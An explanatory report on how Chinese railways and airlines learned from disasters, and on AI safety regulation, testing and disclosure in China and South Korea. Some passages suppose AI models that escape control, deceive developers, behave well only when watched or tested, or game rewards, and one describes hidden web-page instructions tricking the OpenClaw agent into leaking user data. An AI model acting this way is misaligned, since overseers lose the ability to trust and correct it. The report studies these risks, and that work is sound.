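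China had 50,400 km of high-speed line by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026). The network has no widely accepted death rate, but published figures allow a rough upper estimate. Passengers travelled 214 billion kilometres on it in 2013, more than on all other countries' high-speed lines combined (World Bank, 2014). At that level, traffic from 2013 to the end of 2025 would total about 2.8 trillion passenger-kilometres. The known crash deaths are the 40 near Wenzhou and the driver of a train that hit landslide debris in Guizhou province in 2022. That makes at most 15 deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres, and the true rate is probably much lower because traffic grew quickly.

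The improvement since 2011 also looks real. High-speed trains had run for about three years before the collision, then ran for more than 14 years without another like it. The old rate would have produced four or five more, even before allowing for the extra traffic. One crash is a weak basis for a rate, but luck is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

Outsiders can be fairly confident that there has been no second crash like Wenzhou, because hundreds of passengers with phones would have witnessed it. They have no similar way to check how often signals fail or trains come too close together, because only the railway has a full record of these events. That record would show whether the railway was becoming more dangerous before anyone died.

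Officials also did not fully admit why they had changed course. In 2016 Sheng, by then head of the state railway company, said that the lower speeds had nothing to do with deficient technology and that faster trains cost more to maintain. Xiao argues that railway officials used this economic explanation to keep the public out of decisions about speed. Trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line, which had opened with a top speed of 300 km/h, began running at 350 km/h in 2017. The increase could have been reasonable after six years of better testing and maintenance, but the public had little independent evidence for judging it.

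### Chinese airlines after the 1990s

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) once both ran and regulated the country's airline. In the late 1980s it split the airline into several companies, which grew faster than their supply of experienced pilots and mechanics. In 1994 a Soviet-built Tu-154 broke up soon after leaving Xi'an because maintenance workers had swapped two connectors in the autopilot. All 160 people on board died. The four worst crashes of 1992 to 1994 killed about 460 people. Chinese airlines carried roughly 103 million passengers in those years, so these crashes caused about one death for every 220,000 passengers.

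Unlike the railway ministry, the CAAC could not easily set its own standards. Chinese airlines were buying Boeing and Airbus aircraft and wanted to fly to the United States and Europe, where governments can refuse entry to airlines they consider unsafe. A crash in China would damage Boeing's reputation everywhere, so the company trained Chinese pilots, mechanics and officials. The CAAC modelled many of its rules on the American regulator's. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audited the CAAC's oversight, and an airline industry body set up audits of individual airlines.

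The CAAC also began requiring airlines to collect detailed flight data in the late 1990s. Quick access recorders store measurements such as speed, height and engine power throughout every flight. Software picks out dangerous deviations, such as a steep approach or a hard landing, even if the aircraft arrives safely. Managers can find out about a problem without relying on a junior employee to report it, which is valuable in an organisation where bad news harms careers.

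Recorders don't remove fear altogether. Some Chinese airlines fined pilots for deviations, which may have taught them to stay within the measured limits more than to fly well. Recorder data also can't show why a tired or confused crew made a mistake. In 2004, Chinese researchers set up a confidential reporting system, based on an American model, to help explain such mistakes.

Progress was uneven. Two crashes in the spring of 2002 killed 241 people, although a passenger caused one of the crashes by starting a fire. That year the government ended the CAAC's ownership of the main airlines, which left the agency freer to restrain them. In 2007, when air travel was booming, the CAAC announced that it would accept no applications for new airlines until 2010, while the railway ministry was shortening its construction schedules.

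In August 2010 a Henan Airlines jet crashed while landing in fog at Yichun, killing 44 people. The CAAC had earlier found that more than 200 pilots had falsified their flying experience, about half of them at Henan's parent company. Outside standards had not stopped pilots from falsifying the records that inspectors read.

After Yichun, Chinese airlines had no fatal airliner crash for more than 11 years, and in February 2022 the CAAC celebrated 100 million consecutive hours of safe flight. The following month, a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. Counting both crashes, about one passenger in 31 million died from 2010 to 2022, a rate about 140 times lower than in 1992–94. Better aircraft and warning systems made flying several times safer worldwide over the same period, so the CAAC's reforms don't explain all of the improvement.

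### What China has published about the 2022 crash

Under international rules, the country leading an investigation should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. If it needs longer, it is supposed to issue a public statement on each anniversary. The CAAC published a summary of its preliminary report in April 2022. The agency found nothing wrong with the crew's qualifications, the aircraft's maintenance or the weather, and did not give a cause.

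That May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported American officials' preliminary view that flight data indicated someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the aircraft into its dive. American investigators had seen the data because the aircraft was American-made. In its anniversary statements in 2023 and 2024, the CAAC said the investigation was continuing and again named no cause. By the third anniversary, in March 2025, it had not published a final report.

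If someone crashed the aircraft deliberately, other airlines may have had no mechanical fault to correct, but they could still have learned something about cockpit access or pilots' mental health. A State Council team investigated the Yichun accident, and the government's work safety agency released the report within two years. The long silence about this crash suggests that a government that is open about ordinary errors won't necessarily be open about an embarrassing one. The CAAC may have made changes without announcing them, but airlines elsewhere can't learn from those.

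### Whether authoritarian programmes can learn

Both cases count against the strong claim that state-directed industries can't build safety capacity. Drexel and Kelley list the Wenzhou train collision among the Chinese scandals that led to little lasting reform. It was fair to suspect this in 2012, when Osnos found that work on the railways had resumed and that police were following a survivor who tried to visit the site. It is much harder to defend now that the government has abolished the railway ministry and 14 years have passed without a similar collision.

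The cases fit a weaker version of the claim better. The railway ministry ignored most warnings until a disaster that censors couldn't keep quiet, and by then the Party had already turned against its minister. Aviation improved with less public pressure because foreign governments, manufacturers and auditors kept asking questions, and because some of the answers could be found in recorder data. In both industries, the state relied on more than officials volunteering bad news to their superiors.

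Some of these conditions may not last. Weibo was unusually free in 2011, but the authorities tightened control over prominent users two years later, so a similar accident today might produce a weaker outcry. China also now builds its own airliner, the C919, and foreign manufacturers would have less influence over the industry if it no longer needed their aircraft.

### Dan Wang's "engineering state"

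In *Breakneck* (2025), Dan Wang uses China's railways to argue that China is an "engineering state" that builds quickly on a large scale, while the United States is a "lawyerly society" that struggles to complete even popular projects. He wants Americans to learn from China's ability to get things done, but he also thinks that treating people as an engineering problem can be disastrous, citing the one-child policy and the COVID lockdowns.

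The high-speed network supports part of his argument. Gerald Ollivier, a World Bank infrastructure specialist, told Osnos that travelling on it was at least a hundred times safer than going by car, and that about 40 people died on China's roads every five or six hours. A more cautious programme might have led to more deaths by keeping people on the roads for longer. But the World Bank later found that only about a quarter of high-speed passengers had switched from cars and buses, while about half had switched from ordinary trains, so the benefit was smaller than Ollivier's comparison suggests.

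Wu (2025), in *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’*, replies that Wang's contrast is too simple. By one count Wu cites, engineers made up 70 per cent of China's Politburo in 2002 but only 20 per cent in 2017 and 33 per cent in 2022. Wu's more important objection is that a country needs both professions, because engineers build railways, but laws are needed to enforce safety and restrain corruption. He adds that officials who fear punishment for reporting bad news have reason to report success and hide failure.

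Wu's article is a book review and offers little new evidence, but the railway ministry fits his objection well. It was hardly a government of engineers. Liu had left school as a teenager to inspect track, and his deputy chief engineer had little scientific experience. An engineer at the signalling company told Osnos he wasn't surprised to learn that the job had been rushed. People with technical knowledge were available but had no reliable way to stop the work. The CAAC's rules, audits and licences gave technical experts more power to stop work. Wang calls this kind of procedure lawyerly, yet Chinese aviation still grew very fast under it.

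### When the first accident may be the last

Railways and airlines could improve after disasters because each disaster was limited. The Wenzhou crash killed 40 people but left the rest of the network, the government and the investigators intact, so officials could replace the faulty equipment and run the trains again. If a highly capable AI system escaped human control, or helped someone cause a pandemic, there might be no similar chance to correct the mistake.

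A good safety record would also provide little reassurance. If each new frontier model carried a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of releasing ten models without one. Officials could then conclude that their precautions were adequate and continue taking a risk that no railway would accept.

Most AI accidents will probably be much smaller, and developers can learn from those as airlines did. They could keep detailed logs of what AI agents do, much as airlines record flights with quick access recorders, and use software to find cases where an agent exceeded its instructions but caused no harm. A country could also learn from failures abroad, as Chinese airlines learned from decades of other countries' crashes.

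This would work less well for the worst dangers. A hard landing is a milder version of a crash, so reducing hard landings probably makes crashes less likely. But a model deleting the wrong file may be little evidence of whether a more capable model would deceive its developers. A model might also behave well whenever it detects that it is being recorded. To address such faults, a government would have to act on experiments and expert warnings before any disaster. At that stage in the development of high-speed rail, the Railways Ministry was telling Zhao Jian to keep quiet.

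## China's AI programme and its safety record

Private companies compete to build China's leading AI models, whereas a single ministry built the country's early high-speed railway and supervised its own safety. The government sets targets for how widely people use AI, pays some of the cost, and decides what a company must do before it offers a model to the public. In the past few years, government bodies have also begun to study how people might misuse advanced models and how a model might escape human control. Outsiders can see many of these bodies' announcements but far fewer of their findings.

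### Plans, money and private companies

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out a national AI strategy in July 2017. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target size for the core AI industry at each date, rising to a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in 2030. It also called for an initial system of AI law and the ability to assess and control AI's dangers by 2025, but it set no numerical measure of success for either.

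The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. It directs officials to bring AI into science, industry, consumer services, public welfare and government. It also sets targets for adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues the policy. Provincial officials can therefore report progress on adoption as a percentage, but they have no comparable figure for safety.

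Much of the state's support makes computing cheaper. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers for companies to rent computing power, and some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. A national AI investment fund started that January with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Governments also fund research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds models and studies their safety.

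The best-known models nevertheless come from companies, including the large internet businesses Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and the younger AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Private money is also plentiful. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, more than the whole national fund had at its launch.

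American observers disagree about how much of China's AI programme the state controls. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on China. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, thinks government support was a substantial cause of these models' success but not the only one, and describes many developers with different commercial strategies. Remler goes furthest, arguing that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between the state, the armed forces and private business. The companies' backing also varies. Several city governments have invested in Z.ai, while DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund.

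### Which agencies promote AI and which regulate it

| Body | Role in promoting AI | Role in safety |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and coordinates AI Plus | Helped issue the 2023 rules on generative AI |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Develops the AI industry | Publishes warnings about software flaws; its think tank tests models |
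| Cyberspace Administration of China | Helps companies mainly by approving their services | Registers public AI services and guides the national safety framework |
| Ministry of Public Security | None of importance | Sends police to inspect AI companies |
| Ministry of State Security | None of importance | Warns the public about threats |

The Cyberspace Administration is the most powerful of China's AI regulators. It doesn't answer to the ministry that develops the industry, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012. The Cyberspace Administration therefore has less reason than an industry ministry to excuse a company's faults. But it is also a Party body whose oldest task is controlling what people can read online, and it has little reason to publish anything that might embarrass the government.

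The conflict between promoting and regulating AI is clearer in testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which runs the best-known state-backed safety tests, is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A similar overlap exists in TC260, the committee that writes technical standards for AI safety. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety research organisation Concordia AI, reports that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs include people from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team and a police research institute. They are probably among the best-qualified people in the country, but they work for organisations that build models, promote the industry or answer to ministries. The leadership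 includes no one from a consumer group or a body that represents the public.

The rules became milder as agencies that promote the industry took part. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft requiring companies to ensure that their training data and their models' answers were true and accurate. Seven agencies, including the planning commission and MIIT, issued the final version in July. It required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research and internal use. Companies had objected, correctly, that nobody could guarantee accurate answers, so the change may have been sensible as well as convenient for the industry.

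### What a company must do before release

Under the 2023 rules, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if it offers the public an AI service that can influence public opinion. The company first tests its own model, and local officials then test the model with their own questions.

TC260's standard for these tests lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", a category that includes attempts to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, the rights of individuals, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The tests also draw on a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse,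 and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled.

A test like this works reasonably well for offensive or forbidden remarks, which are common and easy to recognise, but poorly for rarer and more serious dangers. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and pass, but even one useful answer to someone making a biological weapon might be too many. The questions also can't reveal a model that behaves well only during tests. The 2024 version of the standard included an instruction for companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but its numerical tests covered neither danger.

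DeepSeek, a registered company, offers its chatbot to the Chinese public under these rules. Yet in the comparison that Remler cites, agents built on its models were far worse than American ones at refusing malicious instructions.

The authorities also check companies after release. Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, reports that nationwide police inspections in 2026 found problems with how more than 60 per cent of the inspected companies obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services had failed to implement the country's cybersecurity protection scheme. The Ministry of Public Security published these results itself, which is evidence that Chinese agencies do not always hide bad news. But it did not name the companies or say how many it had inspected, so customers could not avoid the offenders and researchers could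 not tell whether compliance was improving.

Two large gaps remain in the rules. A company can build a dangerous model and use it in its own research without registering it, because internal use is exempt. The rules also concern services, and a company can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that open-weight models don't need urgent regulation yet but might soon. According to Concordia AI, they also found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of these models and track their spread. They propose a permanent centre for both tasks, with tighter limits on models that would be very dangerous if misused.

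### A gate that could serve other purposes

A registration system designed for political content could also block a model for other reasons. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title. Mythos is the model that Anthropic withheld from general release. Chinese companies have been applying for permission since 2023, whereas the American government had to improvise its release controls in 2026.

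ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* sets out three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model of similar ability to Mythos. The government might barely intervene. It might give access first to ministries, then to trusted companies and only later to consumers. Or it might keep the model inside laboratories and ministries, with the public hearing only rumours. Staged access would give defenders time to repair software before criminals could attack it. Complete secrecy would also keep the model away from criminals, but it would leave very few people who might notice and report its faults.

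Some companies have begun to delay releases themselves. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, records a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model by September 2026 and new limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi by late October. In November, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM 5.4. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's promise to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening". China also introduced new export controls on AI that autumn, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

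### From forbidden content to loss of control

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The second version, from 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The third, from 2026, warns of AI accelerating its own development. These documents show how official thinking has changed, but companies don't have to follow them. The Carnegie Endowment describes the 2025 version as non-binding and as a possible preview of later standards and regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the Cyberspace Administration prefers annual revisions because they let it keep its influence without rushing into new laws.

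Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but it created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Two groups of legal scholars have since published ideas for a general AI law that would address extreme risks. One group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require developers to monitor their models throughout their use and to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control. Concordia AI thinks any future law is now more likely to include such provisions, but says it is still unclear whether there will be one.

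China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025 as a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. The Carnegie Endowment treats it as important evidence of how the Chinese discussion of safety is changing. Later that year, CnAISDA hosted the first full session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. The network gives foreign institutes a contact in China and connects most of the people there who test models, but it has no authority to demand access to a model or delay its release.

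What China's leaders say about AI safety depends on who raised the subject. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to SCSP. The same month, Xi Jinping said in Washington that humans had to keep AI under control. In *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia said that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause designed by American companies. So Beijing's rejection of Amodei's plan is poor evidence that it doesn't care about the danger.

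### What CAICT tests and what it publishes

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for comparing models, in April 2024, and works with an industry association to persuade companies to take part. In 2025, ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still in use. Its review, *Abandoned?*, concluded that CAICT's was "the clear standout in terms of regular updates", according to ChinAI's later *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

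In late 2025, CAICT reported that most of the coding models it had tested lacked adequate safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In early 2026, it tested agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One would expect this after three years of content rules, because companies had been training models to produce acceptable text and had less reason to worry about their actions.

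Until recently, CAICT treated loss of control as a fairly distant problem. A report it published in late 2025 acknowledged the danger but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near future. But a risk's priority should also depend on its severity. If a disaster with a 1 per cent chance would do a thousand times as much harm as one with a 50 per cent chance, its expected harm is 20 times as great.

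In February 2026, CAICT greatly expanded the stated scope of its benchmark to include deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the results it published during 2025 had covered only invented answers and the security of coding models, less than its original 2024 plan included, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building another benchmark, for problems such as leaked data and invented answers. Customers already notice many of these problems themselves.

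CAICT also publishes its results without naming the models that did badly. Companies may be more willing to volunteer if they can't be embarrassed, much as pilots are more willing to report mistakes confidentially. But a pilot's report goes to someone who can change a procedure, whereas nobody outside CAICT and the companies can check whether a developer has fixed an unsafe agent, and buyers can't use the results to choose a safer one.

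### Safety results from companies

The American research firm SemiAnalysis has made the widest count of what Chinese companies publish. It examined 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report on the study, gives these figures:

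| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that particular model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine models in the second row are also counted in the first. The remaining 13 models presumably had some disclosure, but no result for the specific model. For 22 of the 31 models with results, the company published them only after launch, too late to stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

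The percentage makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. A developer may release the same model in several sizes, and many of the 857 were probably too weak to do much harm. A more useful figure would be how many of the most capable models released in 2026 had results. The companies may also have tested models privately, and the registration system requires tests whose results go to officials. Even so, nine results at launch in nearly six years is very few, so outsiders usually have to take the safety of a Chinese developer's models on trust.

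The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies in different countries. The institute, an American charity that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven specialists then graded nine companies from A to F in six areas. The panel included Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

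| Company | Country | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
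| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies do best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta and xAI. This area includes resistance to harmful requests, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated material, all of which Chinese regulation covers. All three companies fail in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced systems.

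None of the three companies had published a full safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The panel thought the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership. It described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That criticism is fair as long as the government has no binding rules on the subject, because the companies and the government can each assume the other is dealing with it.

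The index is biased towards openness, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will score badly. Some indicators depend on whether a company has joined Western or international schemes, such as the European Union's code of practice, or answered the institute's own questionnaire, which Z.ai did but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't. The grades also predate the staged releases and the 2026 framework. Still, Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received a D in the previous edition, from winter 2025, so the index shows no sign of rapid improvement by Chinese companies in the first half of 2026.

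### Researchers and their money

China has more people working on safety than its companies' publications suggest. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose nearly 60 per cent, from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, because monthly counts can jump when researchers hurry to meet conference deadlines. The count also doesn't measure whether any developer used the papers.

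The Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced some of the most substantial safety work. In 2025 its researchers published an approximately 100-page safety assessment of some 20 Chinese and Western models. According to the newsletter Import AI, their concerns and results resembled those of Western researchers. A state-backed laboratory can therefore test for much the same dangers as foreign ones.

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which tests leading models from China and abroad. It measures how well the models can perform dangerous tasks and how well their safeguards work, and combines the two into a risk index. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold.

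Such an index can rise even while safeguards improve. In a simplified example with invented figures, risk equals capability multiplied by the share of dangerous requests a model accepts. If capability rises from 10 to 60 and the share accepted falls from 50 to 30 per cent, the index rises from 5 to 18. When capability grows this fast, safeguards have to improve quickly just to keep risk constant. Since the monitor includes foreign models, its warning applies to the whole industry, not specifically to China. The monitor does show that a Beijing organisation can publish unwelcome results about China's most prominent technology.

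Funding is much harder to trace. Most of the research groups are at universities, which presumably pay for much of the work with state grants. EconoTimes found broad figures for donations but not how much money reached independent safety researchers. The government has a 60 billion yuan investment fund but hasn't published a safety budget, so nobody outside it can calculate the ratio of safety spending to promotion. It is also impossible to check whether safety funding would continue through a bad year for the industry.

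Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had created a new safety department. It also described DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without properly doing the task. Both are encouraging, and DeepSeek's work concerns alignment rather than forbidden content. But a safety department's usefulness depends on how much computing power it gets and whether it can delay a product. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to fix reward hacking, because customers want agents that do their tasks properly.

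### Late but quick, or still thin?

China responded to climate change late but quickly, much as Johnson would have expected. According to *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026), China's leaders came to believe in the danger in the late 2000s, then put great effort into clean energy and cutting emissions from industries such as steel and cement. Chan thinks they could do the same with AI safety if they saw it as a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand.

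The response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China early in 2026, shows how fast the agencies can move. Within about two months of the first warning, they had told companies and the public how to limit the harm. MIIT issued that warning through its database of software flaws on 5 February. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking its user's data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's nickname, and a post about it on a social network drew more than a million views. TC260 soon drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

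OpenClaw was an easy case, though, because it was open-source software that no Chinese ministry had created, its flaws threatened Chinese users directly, and the agencies could warn people without admitting a mistake. A serious fault in a model that the government had promoted as a national success would be a better comparison with the railway. The parallel with climate change is also too optimistic in one important respect. China could fight climate change by building more solar panels and electric cars, which also made it richer and less dependent on imported oil. Some AI safety work similarly helps to sell products, but holding back a powerful model means giving up some of its benefits without gaining a new industry in return.

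On a sceptical reading, adoption targets and weak public criticism keep safety work thin. Researchers do have to think about what they can say. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who began to compare possible futures under AI and then stopped in case the censors objected. But Liu went on to write frankly about an arms race between companies that he felt unable to leave, and the post spread widely. Criticism of AI in general seems fairly safe, but it is much harder to find a Chinese employee, journalist or official publicly accusing a specific company of ignoring a specific danger.

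Both readings fit part of the evidence. China has quickly improved its ability to find faults in AI models, with more papers, broader tests and a national working group where there was little a few years ago. It has been slower to publish the test results, and it has not made anyone clearly responsible for stopping a model that might deceive its developers or escape their control. Refusing to register a model because it failed a test for one of these dangers would be much stronger evidence of change than issuing a fourth version of the framework.

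### Why the state can't take all the credit or blame

The companies' grades vary widely within countries, so they can't be treated as grades for governments. Z.ai and DeepSeek work under the same national rules, but Z.ai scores nearly twice as high. The American companies differ even more, from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic. Mistral comes last, although the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws in the world. A company's managers must therefore matter a good deal, and nine companies are too few to separate the managers' influence from the government's.

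Competition may also explain some of the neglect that critics attribute to state direction. Liu carried on because he expected other companies to build the same models if he stopped, not because an official had given him a target. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, partly because of American export restrictions, and a company short of computing power may be reluctant to use it for safety tests. Cautious behaviour is equally hard to explain. Z.ai might have delayed GLM 5.4 because regulators asked it to, or because its engineers or foreign customers were worried.

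The government is more clearly responsible for what it allows companies to keep private. The Future of Life Institute noted that five American companies published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so even reluctant companies can respond to a requirement. China already makes developers test their models for forbidden content before release. It could also make them test for deception and dangerous capabilities, and publish the results.

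## South Korea's and Japan's AI programmes

Unlike China, South Korea has a law that imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. But the ministry that enforces it also funds the country's national models, and plans to invest directly in a much larger one in 2027. Japan's AI law imposes no duties on developers, though Japan's safety institute has far more money than South Korea's.

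### The contest for a national model

In August 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies can adapt. *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (Nam, 2025) reports that the ministry planned to give the selected companies a "K-AI" label and to spread their models through industry and public services. The ministry supplies the teams with chips and eliminates the weakest after each round.

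The teams had to build models of their own that reached about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, for failing the "sovereignty" requirement. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), it failed because of the weights in one component of its model.

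Safety has a much smaller place in the contest. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgments and 25 for users' opinions in the second round, which ended in August 2026, with no separate mark for safety. The experts may have considered it, since the ministry praised LG AI Research for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI. The country's AI Safety Institute also tested the project's models, according to *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), an interview with the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo. But the published scores don't show whether a team would have lost its place because of a bad result in those tests.

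Users' scores affected the outcome most because they varied most. The gap between the best and worst of the four remaining teams was 5 points in user scores, 4 on benchmarks and 2.4 in expert scores. Motif, a newcomer to the second round, had the best result of the four on one major benchmark but was eliminated, apparently because users found its model less useful. The user panel consisted of 49 professional users and about 185 members of the public. Such a panel can tell whether a chatbot is clumsy, but it is unlikely to discover that a model behaves differently when unobserved.

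### A larger project with the state as shareholder

Even Motif scored only 47 on that benchmark, while the leading American models scored 61 to 63 and the 95 per cent target required more than 57. The ministry concluded that it was spreading its money too thinly. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that each remaining team's support is 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent.

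The ministry therefore plans a separate "frontier AI" project from March 2027. The ministry would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity, which private investors would have to match. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that about 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 newer Nvidia chips and the other 800 billion would buy training data. One option is a special company that brings together the country's best developers. This is a step towards a single national project, although other companies could still build their own models.

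The vice-minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies. In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), he aims instead to come close to China's best open models, and calls the planned model a national security and strategic asset. Meeting that goal would still leave South Korea behind the American companies, so its engineers could learn from faults that other developers had already found. But officials who see the model as a security asset may be less willing to publish its faults.

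The original contest continues, with two finalists due to be chosen in February 2027. They may join the frontier project or develop models for particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes experts who worry that the two programmes will duplicate each other's work, including one who doubts that anyone will choose the weaker model once a better one exists. Some duplication would be useful for safety, because a ministry that had to suspend one Korean model could switch to another.

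### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-performance" AI and "high-impact" AI, which is used for decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. It also requires companies to label some AI-generated material. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that providers of high-impact systems need a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of their safety measures. Developers of high-performance AI may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and report on how they do so.

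A model counts as high-performance if its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and the national models may well fall below that threshold. As a rough estimate, a B200 chip does 10<sup>15</sup> useful calculations a second during training. A thousand of these chips would need about three years to reach the threshold, but a round of the contest lasts well under a year. So unless the teams have many more chips of their own, the law's rules for the most powerful models don't apply to the models the government is paying for. Ten thousand of these chips could reach the threshold in about four months, so the frontier project will probably come under the rules.

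A threshold based on computing power can also miss dangerous models. *Balancing Risk and Innovation*, published on the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog, argues that DeepSeek's efficient training has weakened the link between computing power and ability. The point is sound, though the association's members would like fewer rules.

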